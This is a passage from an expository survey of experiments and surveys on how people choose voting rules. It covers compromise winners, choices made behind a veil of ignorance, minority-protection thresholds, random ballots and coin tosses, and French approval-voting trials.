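To extend their study from students in Zurich and Istanbul to the general public, Ambuehl and Bernheim ran a shorter version with 805 Americans and 712 Swedes. Participants decided, on behalf of five fellow citizens, which of four well-known charities would receive about $20. The results were very similar in the two countries despite their very different political traditions, with no statistically significant difference in the distribution of rules. Scoring rules with *s* above 0.5 were again popular. In the two sets of rankings designed to isolate Condorcet's method, 8.0% of Americans and 5.8% of Swedes chose the Condorcet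 winner both times.

The shorter version had only seven sets of three-option rankings, so the estimated shares for individual rules are less reliable than those for the students. Its results still make it less likely that the preference for compromise is limited to Swiss students or to decisions about chores.

The same respondents read about two imaginary candidates for national leader. Most citizens loved or hated the first, and many would be "devastated" if he won. The second was nobody's favorite, but most citizens would be "ok" with him. About 80% of respondents thought the second candidate better represented the will of the citizens. The descriptions make the polarizing candidate sound alarming, so the 80% figure probably overstates how often people would prefer a compromise candidate in a real campaign. Respondents who had used a higher *s* were only slightly more likely to pick the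 compromise candidate.

Politicians might think differently from the public, since they owe their seats to winning votes. In *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) invited all 2,588 members of Germany's federal and state parliaments to take part in a similar experiment, and 423 responded. The legislators decided which of three political foundations should receive €30 on behalf of five citizens. They saw letters instead of the foundations' names and knew there was a 10% chance that one of their decisions would take effect for a real group.

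All six of their sets of rankings match sets that the Swiss students saw, apart from the labels. In the earlier example with five ballots, about three-quarters of the legislators chose the compromise option over the one that three of the five citizens put first. When four of the five citizens had the same favorite, a quarter of the legislators chose the compromise. The figures for the Swiss students were 86% and 29%.

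A scoring rule was the best match for 73% of the legislators, and 82% of those had an *s* above 0.5. Members of centrist parties favored compromise most, and members of the parties furthest to the left and right least, but no party's average *s* was significantly below 0.5. Years of experience in parliament made no detectable difference.

Ambuehl and colleagues also compared these choices with how strongly the legislators thought citizens felt about each option. On average, the 238 legislators who gave complete estimates thought that a citizen would pay €17.85 to have the money go to their favorite foundation, €6.36 to have it go to their second choice, and €0.71 to stop it going to their last choice. These estimates put the second choice closer in value to the last than to the first, equivalent to an *s* of about 0.38. If each legislator had maximized the total value they estimated, they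 would have chosen the compromise option 30% of the time, but they chose it 56% of the time. They were apparently willing to give up some total benefit to avoid leaving anyone with their last choice.

More than a thousand members of the German public made the same decisions, and their choices did not differ significantly from the legislators'. But when asked to predict other people's choices, they underestimated how often both politicians and the public would choose the compromise. Someone who favors a compromise may therefore wrongly assume that most people would reject it.

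The response rate was only 16%, and legislators who answer academic surveys may differ from those who don't. Ambuehl and colleagues weighted the answers by age, education and party, among other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure.

### From preferred winners to preferred rules

People's choice of winner doesn't establish that most of them support something like the Borda rule, because different rules can elect the same option. Sertel and Kara's students explained their choices, and most of those who chose the Borda winner had not used Borda's method. Ambuehl and Bernheim had mainly their planners' choices as evidence, and few of those planners could have had a particular rule in mind. Of those they quizzed on voting theory, just 2% could name the Borda rule from a description.

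The number *s* is best understood as a summary of how someone chooses, and it is a good one. Ambuehl and Bernheim classified each planner using 16 of the 17 sets of rankings and predicted the choice in the remaining one. Their predictions scored 85% on average, compared with 76% when they kept the same mix of rules but assigned them to planners at random. They also searched for groups of planners who resembled one another more than they resembled any rule on their list. The largest such group contained fewer than 5% of planners, and its choices differed from those of a rule with *s* above 0.8 on just one set of rankings.

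A bigger obstacle is that planners could take the rankings as sincere. The workers didn't know how their rankings would affect the assignment, so they had no reason to misreport them. Voters under the Borda rule do have a reason, as the three C supporters did in the earlier five-ballot example. Someone could think A should win there and still oppose a rule that encourages tactical voting. In the December 2024 revision, Ambuehl and Bernheim conclude that the principles that make manipulation difficult also produce outcomes that people find unappealing.

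Planners were also outsiders, so they gave up nothing when a compromise option won, whereas the three C supporters would lose their favorite despite being a majority. Researchers would need a different kind of experiment to learn whether people choose differently among named rules when their own interests are at stake.

Group size may also matter. A planner who picks C in a group of five can see the one worker who will get their last choice. In a national election, millions of people will get their last choice whichever serious candidate wins. None of these experiments had groups of more than seven, so it is uncertain whether people would give last places as much weight in a large electorate.

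Finally, the way researchers display the rankings could steer the answers. A table that makes it easy to count places might favor scoring rules, while one that makes it easy to compare two options might favor Condorcet's method. Ambuehl and Bernheim guarded against this by randomly giving each planner one of three layouts. One had a column for each worker with the options in order of preference, another listed the workers who had put each option in each place, and the third showed the place each worker gave each option. In all three, planners could hide an option to compare the rest.

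The layout had a modest effect. The Borda rule was a more common match than rules with *s* above 0.8 in the first and third layouts, but a less common one in the second. The second layout may have drawn attention to last places by grouping together everyone who disliked an option. In all three layouts, scoring rules were popular and Condorcet's method was rare.

Leaving information out of the display can affect people's choices far more than changing its layout. In the test described above, 57% of planners chose A when the rankings included the unavailable option, but only 1% did when it was left out. Plurality ballots record even less. In the earlier five-ballot example, the public would learn that C had three votes and A had two, but not that two voters ranked C last. Even people who favor compromise might then see no reason to object to C.

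## Which rule people choose when their own interests are at stake

Unlike Ambuehl and Bernheim's planners, participants in some experiments choose a voting rule that will affect their own earnings. Some already know which results would pay them most, while others learn this only after choosing. The second group chooses behind a veil of ignorance, an idea experimenters borrowed from the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls.

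People can still choose selfishly behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know which position they will end up in. Someone who cares only about money and is equally likely to end up in any position will choose the rule with the highest average payoff, which also gives the group the most in total. To detect a concern for fairness, an experimenter needs rules with the same average payoff, so that a selfish person has no reason to prefer one over another.

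### Plurality or approval voting

In *Choosing an Electoral Rule*, Bol, Blais and colleagues (2023) gave 252 people in Britain and France, many of them university students, a personal stake in the results of experimental elections. Each session had 21 participants, one at each position on a scale from 0 to 20. Five candidates, A to E, stood at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. After each election, participants received 9 points minus their distance from the winner, with a minimum of zero.

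To gain experience, participants held four elections under plurality and four under approval voting, keeping the same position throughout each set of four. C, the candidate in the center, won 64% of these elections, and A and E never won. Races were closer under approval voting, so B and D won slightly more often. The table shows how the number of different winners affects the distribution of points.

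| Position | Points if C wins all four elections | Points if C wins two and B and D win one each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 or 15 | 16 | 17 |
| 10 | 36 | 26 |
| Average of all 21 positions | 15.4 | 14.9 |

Under approval voting, an average of 19 of the 21 participants earned at least one point in four actual elections, compared with 17.6 under plurality. The average total was 15 points under both rules.

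Participants then chose the rule for two more elections, with new positions each time. They knew their position when choosing the rule for one election but not for the other. Each participant named a rule without negotiating, although Bol and colleagues describe this as choosing a bargaining protocol. The computer then applied one randomly selected participant's choice, so participants gained nothing by naming a rule other than the one they wanted.

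Participants chose approval voting 60% of the time when they knew their position and 62% behind the veil. Self-interest could have influenced many choices without changing these totals much, because plurality tended to favor people in the center and approval voting tended to favor those further out. Bol and colleagues therefore calculated how many more points approval voting had given than plurality to each person's new position and its mirror image on the scale. Among people who knew their position, those with the most to gain from approval voting were about 30 percentage points more likely to choose it than those with the most to lose, but the relationship was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

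Bol and colleagues measured egalitarian values by asking participants whether they agreed with two statements, including that the country would have far fewer problems if people were treated more equally. When participants did not know their position, the most egalitarian were about 30 points more likely to choose approval voting than the least egalitarian. When they knew their position, the difference was about 15 points. The experiment was too small to establish that knowing one's position weakened the effect.

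Egalitarian values predicted which rule people chose only in sessions where approval voting had spread the points more widely. This suggests that egalitarians were responding to the results rather than to the freedom to approve several candidates. But they may have been mistaken about the next election. Different winners even out payoffs over four elections with fixed positions, but the rule they were choosing applied to only one election, in which a win for B leaves seven people with nothing and a win for C leaves four. Participants may have come to associate approval voting with equality. At the end, 46% rated approval voting fairer than plurality, and 25% rated plurality fairer.

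The experiment was also a mild test of self-interest, because choosing the less profitable rule cost participants little. The two rules usually produced similar results, and earnings depended on a participant's average points across three elections, at €1 a point in France and £3 a point in Britain.

### Committees that represent unequal groups

Knowing one's position made a clearer difference in Weber's (2014) experiment, *Choosing Voting Systems behind the Veil of Ignorance*. The 223 participants, mostly undergraduates in Amsterdam, chose voting systems for committees in which each member represents a group, as ministers represent their countries in the Council of the European Union.

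Theorists disagree about how much more influence a larger group should have. Under Penrose's square-root rule, a representative's power is proportional to the square root of the group's size. Power here means the share of all possible vote combinations in which the representative's vote would decide the outcome. The rule is meant to give individuals equal influence. A person's chance of deciding a vote within their own group falls roughly with the square root of the group's size, so the group's power on the committee has to rise at the same rate.

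A rival rule makes power proportional to size itself, using a different measure of power, the Shapley–Shubik index. If representatives join a coalition one by one, a representative's index is the share of all possible orders in which their arrival gives the coalition enough support to win.

Weber didn't explain either theory to participants. They saw diagrams of which combinations of groups could pass a proposal, and repeatedly chose between two systems. Each set of decisions drew on three systems, one that followed the square-root rule, one that followed the proportional rule and one that followed neither.

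One set had groups of 19, 15, 3 and 3 people. Under the square-root system, a proposal passed if the largest group and at least two others supported it. Under the proportional system, it passed if the two largest groups both supported it, so the small groups had no influence. The table gives each person's chance of getting the result they want if the members of each group agree and each group is equally likely to be for or against a proposal.

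| Group | Square-root system | Proportional system |
|---|---|---|
| 19 people | 75% | 75% |
| 15 people | 62.5% | 75% |
| Either group of 3 | 62.5% | 50% |
| Average of all 40 people | 68.4% | 71.3% |

Participants knew that one of their choices might take effect. A computer would then cast the votes, and everyone who got the result they wanted would receive €12.50.

Behind the veil of ignorance, participants chose the proportional system over the square-root system 62% of the time when members of each group shared the same preference. Self-interest might explain this, since the proportional system usually offered a better average chance of winning. But participants chose it 63% of the time in another version, where each individual's preference was random and the two systems offered almost identical chances. Weber suggests that proportional power matches people's intuitive sense of a good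 system. If so, that intuition doesn't always protect minorities, such as the experiment's two groups of three.

Participants who knew their group mostly chose the voting systems that benefited it. In a set of decisions with five groups, members of one of the smallest groups had a 53% chance of success under the proportional system, 59% under the square-root system and 66% under the system that followed neither rule. They tended to prefer the systems that gave them a higher chance. Members of the largest group, who did worst under the system that followed neither rule, usually rejected it.

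The diagrams were hard to follow, and 81 of the 223 participants said they had chosen more or less at random. This confusion probably weakened the preference for the proportional system behind the veil. The self-interest of participants who knew their group is more striking because it was still obvious despite the confusion.

### When a majority gains a little and a minority loses a lot

Voting rules for yes-or-no decisions can differ in how many votes a proposal needs to pass. Suppose five people are considering a policy that would give each a two-thirds chance of gaining €2 and a one-third chance of losing €5. Before voting, each person learns whether they would gain or lose, and votes accordingly.

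If three people gain and two lose, the gains total €6 and the losses €10. A simple majority would adopt the policy anyway, at a net loss of €4. If four people gain and one loses, the group is €3 better off. Requiring four votes therefore lets the policy pass exactly when it benefits the group overall. Requiring all five would block it even when four people gain.

| Votes needed | Group's average gain |
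|---|---|
| 3 | €0.99 |
| 4 | €2.30 |
| 5 | €1.32 |

In general, the best threshold is the number of voters times the average loss, divided by the sum of the average loss and the average gain, and rounded up. Here that is 5 × 5 ÷ 7, or about 3.6, which rounds up to 4. The formula does not include the probability of losing because the vote reveals how many people have lost.

In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020) asked 130 participants in Nuremberg to choose a threshold, the number of votes needed to pass a policy, for each of 21 policies before learning their own gain or loss. If a policy offers large gains to a few and small losses to many, the best threshold can be as low as one vote.

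| Best threshold | Average threshold chosen | Participants choosing the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 39% |
| 2 | 2.59 | 27% |
| 3 | 3.08 | 35% |
| 4 | 3.60 | 24% |
| 5 | 3.90 | 48% |

Participants adjusted the threshold in the right direction, but not far enough. If everyone voted according to their own gain or loss, the thresholds participants chose would produce 63% of the gains available under the best thresholds. A simple majority for every policy would produce 59%, so letting people tailor the rule would be only slightly better.

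Participants gave minorities too much protection about as often as too little. When the best threshold was four votes, for instance, a third of choices were for unanimity. In 16% of choices, participants protected the wrong side, for example by making a policy hard to pass when its few supporters had far more at stake than its many opponents. These choices accounted for 59% of the lost gains. Many participants also raised the threshold when losses became more likely, although the likelihood of losses should not have affected their choice.

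*Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* (Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reported that most participants avoided extreme thresholds and that minorities received too little protection. In the 2020 version, only 6% of participants never chose an extreme threshold, and there was no general bias toward simple majority.

We can learn little about generosity from these choices, because someone who might turn out to be the person losing €5 has a selfish reason to want four votes instead of three. The experiment mainly tests whether people can recognize a rule that protects minorities well when such a rule would serve their own interests, and many could not.

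### Choosing a threshold after learning the stakes

Generosity is easier to detect when people already know whether they will gain or lose. In *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms*, Engelmann and Grüner (2017) gave each member of a five-person group a private gain or loss of up to €7 from a proposal, then asked how many yes votes it should need to pass. A selfish person who stands to gain should choose one, so that their own vote can pass the proposal, while a selfish person who stands to lose should choose five, so that their own vote can block it.

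A substantial share of participants chose neither extreme and proposed thresholds closer to the one that was best for the group. Confusion could explain some of this, since many people in Nuremberg chose badly even when choosing well was in their interest. But when Engelmann and Grüner changed the possible gains and losses so that a different threshold was best, choices shifted toward it, which confusion alone would not explain.

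This generosity mostly disappeared when participants voted on the proposal itself. Engelmann and Grüner suggest being asked to choose a rule makes people feel they ought to do the right thing. Even so, when gains and losses were lopsided, groups that chose their own thresholds earned slightly more in total than groups that had to use a simple majority.

In an experiment reported in *When Do Conflicting Parties Share Political Power?* (Battaglini and Mechtenberg, 2015), a privileged group chose between a simple-majority rule that favored it and a proportional rule that shared power with a weaker group. The privileged group rarely shared power voluntarily, but it shared power more often when the weaker group could punish it, even though punishing was costly and a purely selfish group would not have done it.

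People therefore still show some concern for fairness when they know their own position, but how much probably depends on what they would give up by acting on it. Many of Engelmann and Grüner's participants chose more moderate thresholds when they had less to gain or lose. The participants in Britain and France gave up little by following their values, while Weber's participants could see a chance of winning €12.50 and mostly pursued it. No single estimate of the strength of the fairness motive would apply to all these experiments.

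Small stakes are a bigger problem for this research than student participants. Weber thought his results probably didn't depend on using students, and Ambuehl and Bernheim found that students and the general public made similar choices for others. But if people become less generous when they have more to lose, experiments with a few euros at stake will overstate how fairly voters would choose a rule that could keep their party out of power for years. Participants also chose alone, without hearing from parties or campaigners which rule was in their interest.

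### French voters and four voting rules

Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2015), in *Citizens' Preferences about Voting Rules*, studied people with real political loyalties. In the three weeks before the first round of the 2012 French presidential election, visitors to a website could read about four voting rules and use each one to vote for the actual candidates. One of the four was France's official two-round system, a plurality vote with a runoff if nobody wins a majority. Visitors then said which rule they liked best.

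The analysis covers 5,154 people. After weighting to match the official first-round result, 41% preferred ranked-choice voting, 27% approval voting, 24% the official two-round system and 8% plurality. The share who preferred the official system varied widely depending on people's favorite candidate.

| Favorite candidate | Official first-round vote | Supporters preferring the two-round system |
|---|---|---|
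| Nicolas Sarkozy | 27% | 41% |
| François Hollande | 29% | 28% |
| Marine Le Pen | 18% | 19% |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 11% | 12% |
| François Bayrou | 9% | 9% |
| Eva Joly | 2% | 3% |

Sarkozy and Hollande were the only candidates with a realistic chance of winning. After controlling for ideology, age, education and other factors, their supporters were about 20 percentage points more likely than other people to prefer the official system. Right-wing voters were about 10 points more likely than others to prefer it, whoever their favorite candidate was, and they also liked plurality more. These voters may care less about being able to express several preferences, or be more comfortable with familiar rules. The survey had no questions that could separate these explanations.

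A smaller difference was that people who planned to vote for someone other than their favorite candidate in the first round were about 6 points less likely to prefer the two-round system. This difference was not statistically significant when Blais, Laslier and colleagues measured self-interest by the favorite candidate's share of the vote.

Self-interest predicted people's opinions of the unfamiliar rules poorly. Hollande won under all four rules in the experiment, but approval voting greatly helped Bayrou, a centrist whom 41% of voters approved. Supporters of Hollande and Sarkozy therefore had most reason to dislike approval voting, yet they were only 3 points less likely than others to prefer it, which was not a statistically significant difference. They were 15 points less likely to prefer ranked-choice voting, which hardly changed the leading candidates' prospects. Few people could have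 foreseen these effects, because the website did not publish results until the election was over. Hoffmann and Renes (2022), in *Flip a Coin or Vote?*, also found that participants' preferences among decision rules seemed to follow the payoffs the rules had actually produced, not those that theory predicted.

The French participants were volunteers who were more left-wing and more highly educated than the electorate. Only 488 of them preferred a right-wing party, and weighting raised that group to 41% of the sample. Participants also had their own favorite candidates, whereas laboratory experiments assign positions at random. Supporters of the two main parties may therefore like the official system partly because they are more content with French politics in general.

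Blais, Laslier and colleagues also describe other studies, with mixed results on whether people prefer rules that help their party. After Colorado considered dividing its electoral votes in proportion to its popular vote in 2004, John Aldrich and colleagues studied American opinion about doing this in each state. People were much more likely to support the change if their party usually lost in their state. But Patrick Fournier and colleagues found no sign of partisan self-interest among members of citizens' assemblies in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, who spent almost a year studying electoral systems before recommending one. Voters in both Canadian provinces later rejected the assemblies' proposals, though partisan considerations do not seem to have been decisive.

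Bol and colleagues argue that real electoral reforms often resemble a choice behind a veil of ignorance, since it is unclear which parties will benefit in the long run. In France, it was much easier to tell who benefited from the official two-round system than from the unfamiliar rules. Supporters of minor candidates could know that the two-round system gave their candidate almost no chance, even if they did not understand approval voting.

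## Whether people accept decisions made by lot

Under a random ballot, everyone votes for one option, an official draws a single ballot at random, and the option on it wins. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even minor candidates could have won France's 2012 presidential election, with Bayrou having about a 9% chance and Joly about 2%. Theorists take the rule seriously, even though it sounds like an odd way to choose a president, because it treats all voters equally and gives them no reason to vote tactically.

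A coin toss between two options, by contrast, gives each a 50% chance however many people want it. When people are chosen by lot, as courts do for juries, chance determines only who makes the decision, and those people then discuss it and give reasons.

### Drawing one ballot from a hat

In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, the political theorist Saunders (2010) calls the random ballot "lottery voting". He considers it democratic because the result depends on how people vote, and egalitarian because every voter has the same chance of deciding it. He therefore thinks defenders of majority rule need an argument beyond democracy and equality.

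Voters also have no reason to misreport what they want. A voter's ballot matters only if the official draws it, and then the option it names wins, so voters do best by naming their favorite. Bol and colleagues relied on the same logic when they let one randomly selected participant choose the rule.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that very few rules have this property. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) covers every rule that uses voters' rankings, with or without chance. Any such rule that never rewards misreporting must amount to a random choice among procedures in which either one voter has all the influence or only two fixed options can win. One example is to draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them, but that could elect something that everyone likes less than an option still in the hat. With three or more options, the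 only way to prevent this without rewarding misreporting is to let a single voter's ballot decide, whether or not chance picks the voter. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) explains that the random ballot is the only such rule that treats all voters equally.

Gibbard called all these schemes "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions. One defect is that a random ballot can't choose a compromise that is nobody's favorite. Suppose one voter ranks A over B over C, another ranks C over B over A, and both like B almost as much as their favorite. Both would prefer B to an even chance of A or C, but a random ballot would give them A or C. In one of the earlier examples, most of Ambuehl and Bernheim's planners chose a compromise of this kind.

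### A 60–40 split

Suppose 60 people want option A and 40 want option B. A majority vote satisfies 60 people. A random ballot satisfies 60 with probability 0.6 and 40 with probability 0.4, an average of 52. The table also shows the results if the same people split the same way over ten decisions.

| | Majority vote | Random ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A wins a single decision | 100% | 60% |
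| Average number of people satisfied | 60 | 52 |
| Average wins for the 60 over ten decisions | 10 | 6 |
| Average wins for the 40 over ten decisions | 0 | 4 |
| Chance that the 40 win none of the ten | 100% | 0.6% |
| Chance that the 40 win six or more | 0% | 17% |

The random ballot looks like a poor choice for a single decision. Based on the Swedish experiments, satisfying eight fewer people out of 100 would lower average acceptance by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming losers resent a draw no more than they resent a vote.

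Saunders's main argument for the random ballot is that it almost guarantees the minority some wins over ten decisions, while a minority that always loses under majority rule has no real influence. The argument is much weaker if people change sides between decisions. If everyone has a 60% chance of being in the majority each time, a majority vote gives each person an average of six wins in ten and a random ballot gives them 5.2. Saunders accepts that the better rule depends on circumstances like these.

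Another objection is that under a random ballot, any option that gets a vote can win, even a terrible one. An option with one vote in 100 has about a 10% chance of winning at least once in ten decisions. Saunders says we may want to exclude groups such as the Ku Klux Klan because their policies are unjust, not because they are a minority. A group using a random ballot would therefore need to agree beforehand which options are tolerable.

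### Equal arguments, but no coin toss

Most research on public acceptance concerns coin tosses and equal-chance lotteries, which ignore how many people want each option. In *Decisions by coin toss* (2010), the psychologists Keren and Teigen ran ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the first, a car accident has left a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man in critical condition, and the hospital has one intensive care unit free. One doctor wants to save the woman because the man caused the accident, while another wants to save the man because he has longer to live.

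Some participants judged which argument was stronger, or whether the arguments were equally strong. Others decided what to do and could choose to toss a coin. Later experiments used the same design for other decisions.

| Decision | Judged the arguments equal | Chose a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to save after the accident | 59% | 17% |
| The same, but asked what was fairest | 76% | 36% |
| Which of two patients gets a kidney | 53% | 26% |
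| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether to go to a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

In the three medical versions, far more people considered the arguments equal than were willing to toss a coin. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. People therefore seem to object less to tossing a coin when less is at stake. However, reducing the stakes within the accident story made no difference. When the choice was between an 80% and a 40% chance of survival, 29% chose the coin, compared with 31% in the original life-and-death version.

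Keren and Teigen's participants did not consistently judge coin tosses to be fair, although the researchers describe them in their subtitle as "inappropriate but fair". Participants who rated the fairness of using a coin in the accident story gave it an average of only 2.84 on a scale from 0 to 10. But when another group compared four random methods of choosing whom to save, more people chose the coin as the fairest (39%) than any other method. People can recognize that a coin gives both patients the same chance and still think it is an unfair way to decide, because they expect a doctor to have a reason.

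An unpublished experiment that Keren and Teigen mention supports this explanation. In the scenario, a doctor who cannot decide between two treatments for one cancer patient tosses a coin. Participants strongly disliked the idea, even though there was no second patient to treat unfairly.

Support for a lottery also depends heavily on how it is described. In the accident story, 30% would "toss a coin", 67% would "use a random device" and 78% would give both victims "an equal chance". A majority could therefore support a lottery in a survey about equal chances but reject it if they had to watch the draw.

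### When chance becomes more acceptable

People accept a coin toss more readily when the claims are equal, but they may need a comparison to notice that equality. Keren and Teigen replaced the man and the older woman with two middle-aged women and left out who was to blame. Participants who saw this new version first rated the coin toss no more acceptable than participants who saw the original first (3.03 and 3.31 out of 10). When shown second, the new version got a rating of 5.51 and the original got 1.70.

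Deadlock had a clearer effect. When the story emphasized that both doctors were firmly set on their own view, 48% chose the coin, up from 23%. When a third doctor asked whether anyone had a better idea, 40% chose the coin. Nobody voted in these stories, but the results suggest that people might accept a decision by lot more readily after a vote has failed to settle the matter. Some tied elections are decided by lot. In January 2018, Virginia officials drew a name from a bowl to settle a tied race for the state's House of Delegates. The voters had given both candidates an equal claim to the seat, and a random ballot would also have given each a 50% chance.

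Fear of bias also makes people more willing to accept a coin toss. In another version of the kidney decision, where the doctor was distantly related to one of the patients, the average acceptability of a coin toss rose from 3.73 to 5.53 out of 10, about the same as for giving the kidney to either patient.

It may also matter who tosses the coin. Keren and Teigen describe an experiment by Jane Beattie and colleagues in which participants imagined being the trustee of an estate and having to settle which of two daughters would inherit a valuable piano. 63% preferred that someone they knew toss a coin, and 29% preferred to decide themselves. The stakes are lower than in a life-or-death decision, and a trustee who has someone else toss the coin avoids responsibility for both the decision and the toss.

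Judges have much less freedom to use chance, because their job is to give reasons. Michigan's supreme court reprimanded a judge for tossing a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. But after a shipwreck in 1841, another American judge found a man guilty for his part in throwing people from an overcrowded lifeboat, reasoning that he should have drawn lots. The people in the lifeboat had equal rights to a place, and the judge saw no better way to choose among them.

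People may accept chance more easily when it looks like skill. Italy reached the final of the 1968 European football championship by winning a coin toss against the Soviet Union, and penalty kicks later replaced the toss. Keren and Teigen argue that penalties also depend mostly on luck, but people see them as a test of skill.

### A lottery for nuclear waste

Most of these participants were students reading about imaginary emergencies. *Fairness and Competence in Democratic Decisions* (Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey, 1997) reports a survey of the Swiss public about a real decision, where to put a nuclear waste facility. In 1993, when four communities were still possible sites, interviewers described seven ways of choosing among technically suitable sites. The table shows how many of 206 respondents rated each way at least 4 out of 6 for acceptability.

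| Procedure | Found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Negotiation until a community agrees | 70% |
| Existing procedure, with expert review and a local veto | 58% |
| Decision by foreign experts | 35% |
| National referendum | 34% |
| Equal-chance lottery | 26% |
| Payment to communities that volunteer | 20% |
| Site goes to the community willing to pay least to avoid it | 3% |

The lottery also came fifth for fairness. Respondents were about 10 percentage points more likely to accept it for each point higher they rated its fairness on a six-point scale. Equal chances alone, then, did not convince most people that the lottery was fair. In an Austrian survey that Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues cite, 62% of respondents rejected a lottery as unfair even when it would choose among communities that were about equal on the criteria they considered important.

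Dislike of chance can't fully explain the Swiss results, because the national referendum was only slightly more popular than the lottery. Both could force the facility on a community, whereas the two most popular procedures let the community refuse. Local consent wasn't enough to make a procedure popular, though, since few people liked paying communities that volunteered.

Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues conclude that people accept lotteries only when someone has already ruled out incompetent results. Their example is the University of Basel, which assigned professors to subjects by lottery in the seventeenth century. The mathematician Jakob Bernoulli ended up teaching medicine, but the university had supposedly appointed only scholars who could teach any subject. The Swiss survey suggests that screening is not enough to win acceptance, because respondents knew that the lottery would include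 only suitable sites. They may have doubted that any site was safe.

Some research funders apply the same principle by drawing lots among applications that reviewers have already judged good enough. In *Dealing With Randomness*, the economists Osterloh and Frey favor choosing people and projects at random, but only after careful selection. They argue that random choice gives outsiders and new ideas a chance and makes corruption harder. These arguments are about producing better results, and rejected applicants might still want to know why they lost to an equally good proposal.

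### A coin or a vote

People who dislike deciding for others by coin toss might still choose a coin toss for themselves if it improved their chances. *Flip a coin or vote* reports an experiment in which 150 participants, in groups of three, decided whether to carry out projects that would earn some members money and cost others money. They repeatedly chose between two procedures, from options that included a majority vote, a coin toss and never carrying out the project.

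Participants overwhelmingly preferred voting to the coin before learning their own gain or loss, and most still preferred it afterward, whether they stood to gain or lose. They had a selfish reason to prefer voting, because gains and losses were equally likely in most sessions. If the other two members are equally likely to be for or against a project, a member gets their way 75% of the time under majority rule and 50% of the time with a coin.

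The results changed when the alternative to the coin was not to carry out the project at all. Participants who would gain from the project tended to choose the coin, while those who would lose wanted no project. Self-interest best predicted their choices, which showed no sign of concern for fairness.

If voters thought the same way about a random ballot, a permanent minority of 40% would welcome it and the majority would reject it, because the majority's chance of winning would fall from 100% to 60%. The people who would gain most from the rule would be too few to adopt it by majority vote.

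### Choosing people by lot

Support for citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot, is weak evidence of support for choosing policies by lot. A random ballot works like an assembly with one member. If 60% of a large population favors a policy, a random ballot adopts it 60% of the time, but a randomly chosen assembly of 100 has about a 97% chance of containing a majority in favor, before discussion changes anyone's mind. An assembly that decides by majority vote therefore does little for a permanent minority.

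In spring 2020, a survey of more than 15,000 adults in 15 Western European countries asked whether randomly selected citizens should make decisions instead of politicians. On a scale from 0 to 10, the typical answer was slightly below the midpoint. About 18% called it a very bad idea and 6% a very good one. The survey asked about a stronger role than most real citizens' assemblies have, since most only advise politicians.

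Support was higher among people with less education and those who felt less competent in politics. People with the lowest opinion of political elites rated the idea 2.7 points higher than those with the highest opinion, after controlling for other differences. Some of this support may therefore reflect distrust of politicians more than trust in random selection.

The survey also told half the respondents how many people in their country shared their views on European integration, social benefits and immigration. These respondents were generally more willing to let an assembly decide an issue when more people agreed with them. Between the lowest and highest possible levels of agreement, support for an assembly rose by about 1.4 points on social benefits but only 0.35 on immigration. So at least some of the support for assemblies depends on people expecting the decision to go their way.

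## Trials of other ballots beside French elections

Since 2002, French researchers have let voters try unfamiliar voting rules before giving their opinion of them. During the first round of a presidential election, people leaving an official polling station can cast a second, non-binding vote on the same candidates under another rule. In surveys about lotteries and citizens' assemblies, by contrast, most respondents judge procedures they have never used.

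The researchers copy the official procedure as closely as they can. Baujard and Igersheim's *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting* describes the trials of 2002 and 2007. Voters received a letter about the new rule roughly a week beforehand, and on election day they found the usual booths, envelopes and locked ballot box. Ballots were anonymous, and only people who had just voted officially could take part.

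The table lists the main trials. Majority judgment, explained below, is a rule that uses verbal grades such as "Good" and "Poor".

| Year | Places | Rules tested | Participants | Share of official voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Gy-les-Nonains, Orsay | Approval | 2,597 | 78% |
| 2007 | Cigné, Louvigny, Illkirch-Graffenstaden | Approval, evaluative | 2,836 | 62% |
| 2007 | Orsay | Majority judgment | 1,752 | 74% |
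| 2007 | Faches-Thumesnil | Ranking | 960 | 60% |
| 2012 | Louvigny, Saint-Étienne, Strasbourg | Approval, evaluative | 2,340 | 54% |
| 2017 | Hérouville-Saint-Clair, Strasbourg | Approval, evaluative | 1,677 | 55% |
| 2022 | Strasbourg | Approval, evaluative, majority judgment | 933 | 49% |

The early participation rates were high partly because of where the trials were held. Gy-les-Nonains is a village where neighbors could see who took part, and 92% did. Orsay is a university town with many researchers. But participation also fell where the location stayed the same, from 59% in 2012 to 49% in 2022 at one hall in Strasbourg.

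### Approving and grading, 2002 and 2007

Laslier and Vander Straeten (2003) report in *Approval Voting* that comments on the 2002 trial were usually enthusiastic. Participants spoiled only ten ballots and approved an average of 3.15 of the 16 candidates. They clearly knew how to fill in the ballot, but may not have understood how approvals would decide a winner.

In 2007 the researchers added a questionnaire, and 1,275 people returned it. Of those who answered the question about clarity, 84% found approval voting at least fairly clear, and 89% said the same of evaluative voting with grades of 0, 1 and 2. Baujard and Igersheim suggest that people were already familiar with grading from school and sport. Among the things they liked, 247 people mentioned being able to express more, and 75 people mentioned the voting methods among the things they disliked.

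Baujard and Igersheim also report that 75% thought approval voting suitable for official elections and 88% thought the same of evaluative voting. These figures are too high because they are shares of all answers, and people could name several kinds of election. Of the 1,275 people who returned a questionnaire, 387 (30%) would not use approval voting for any election and 216 (17%) would not use evaluative voting, which still leaves clear majorities open to both.

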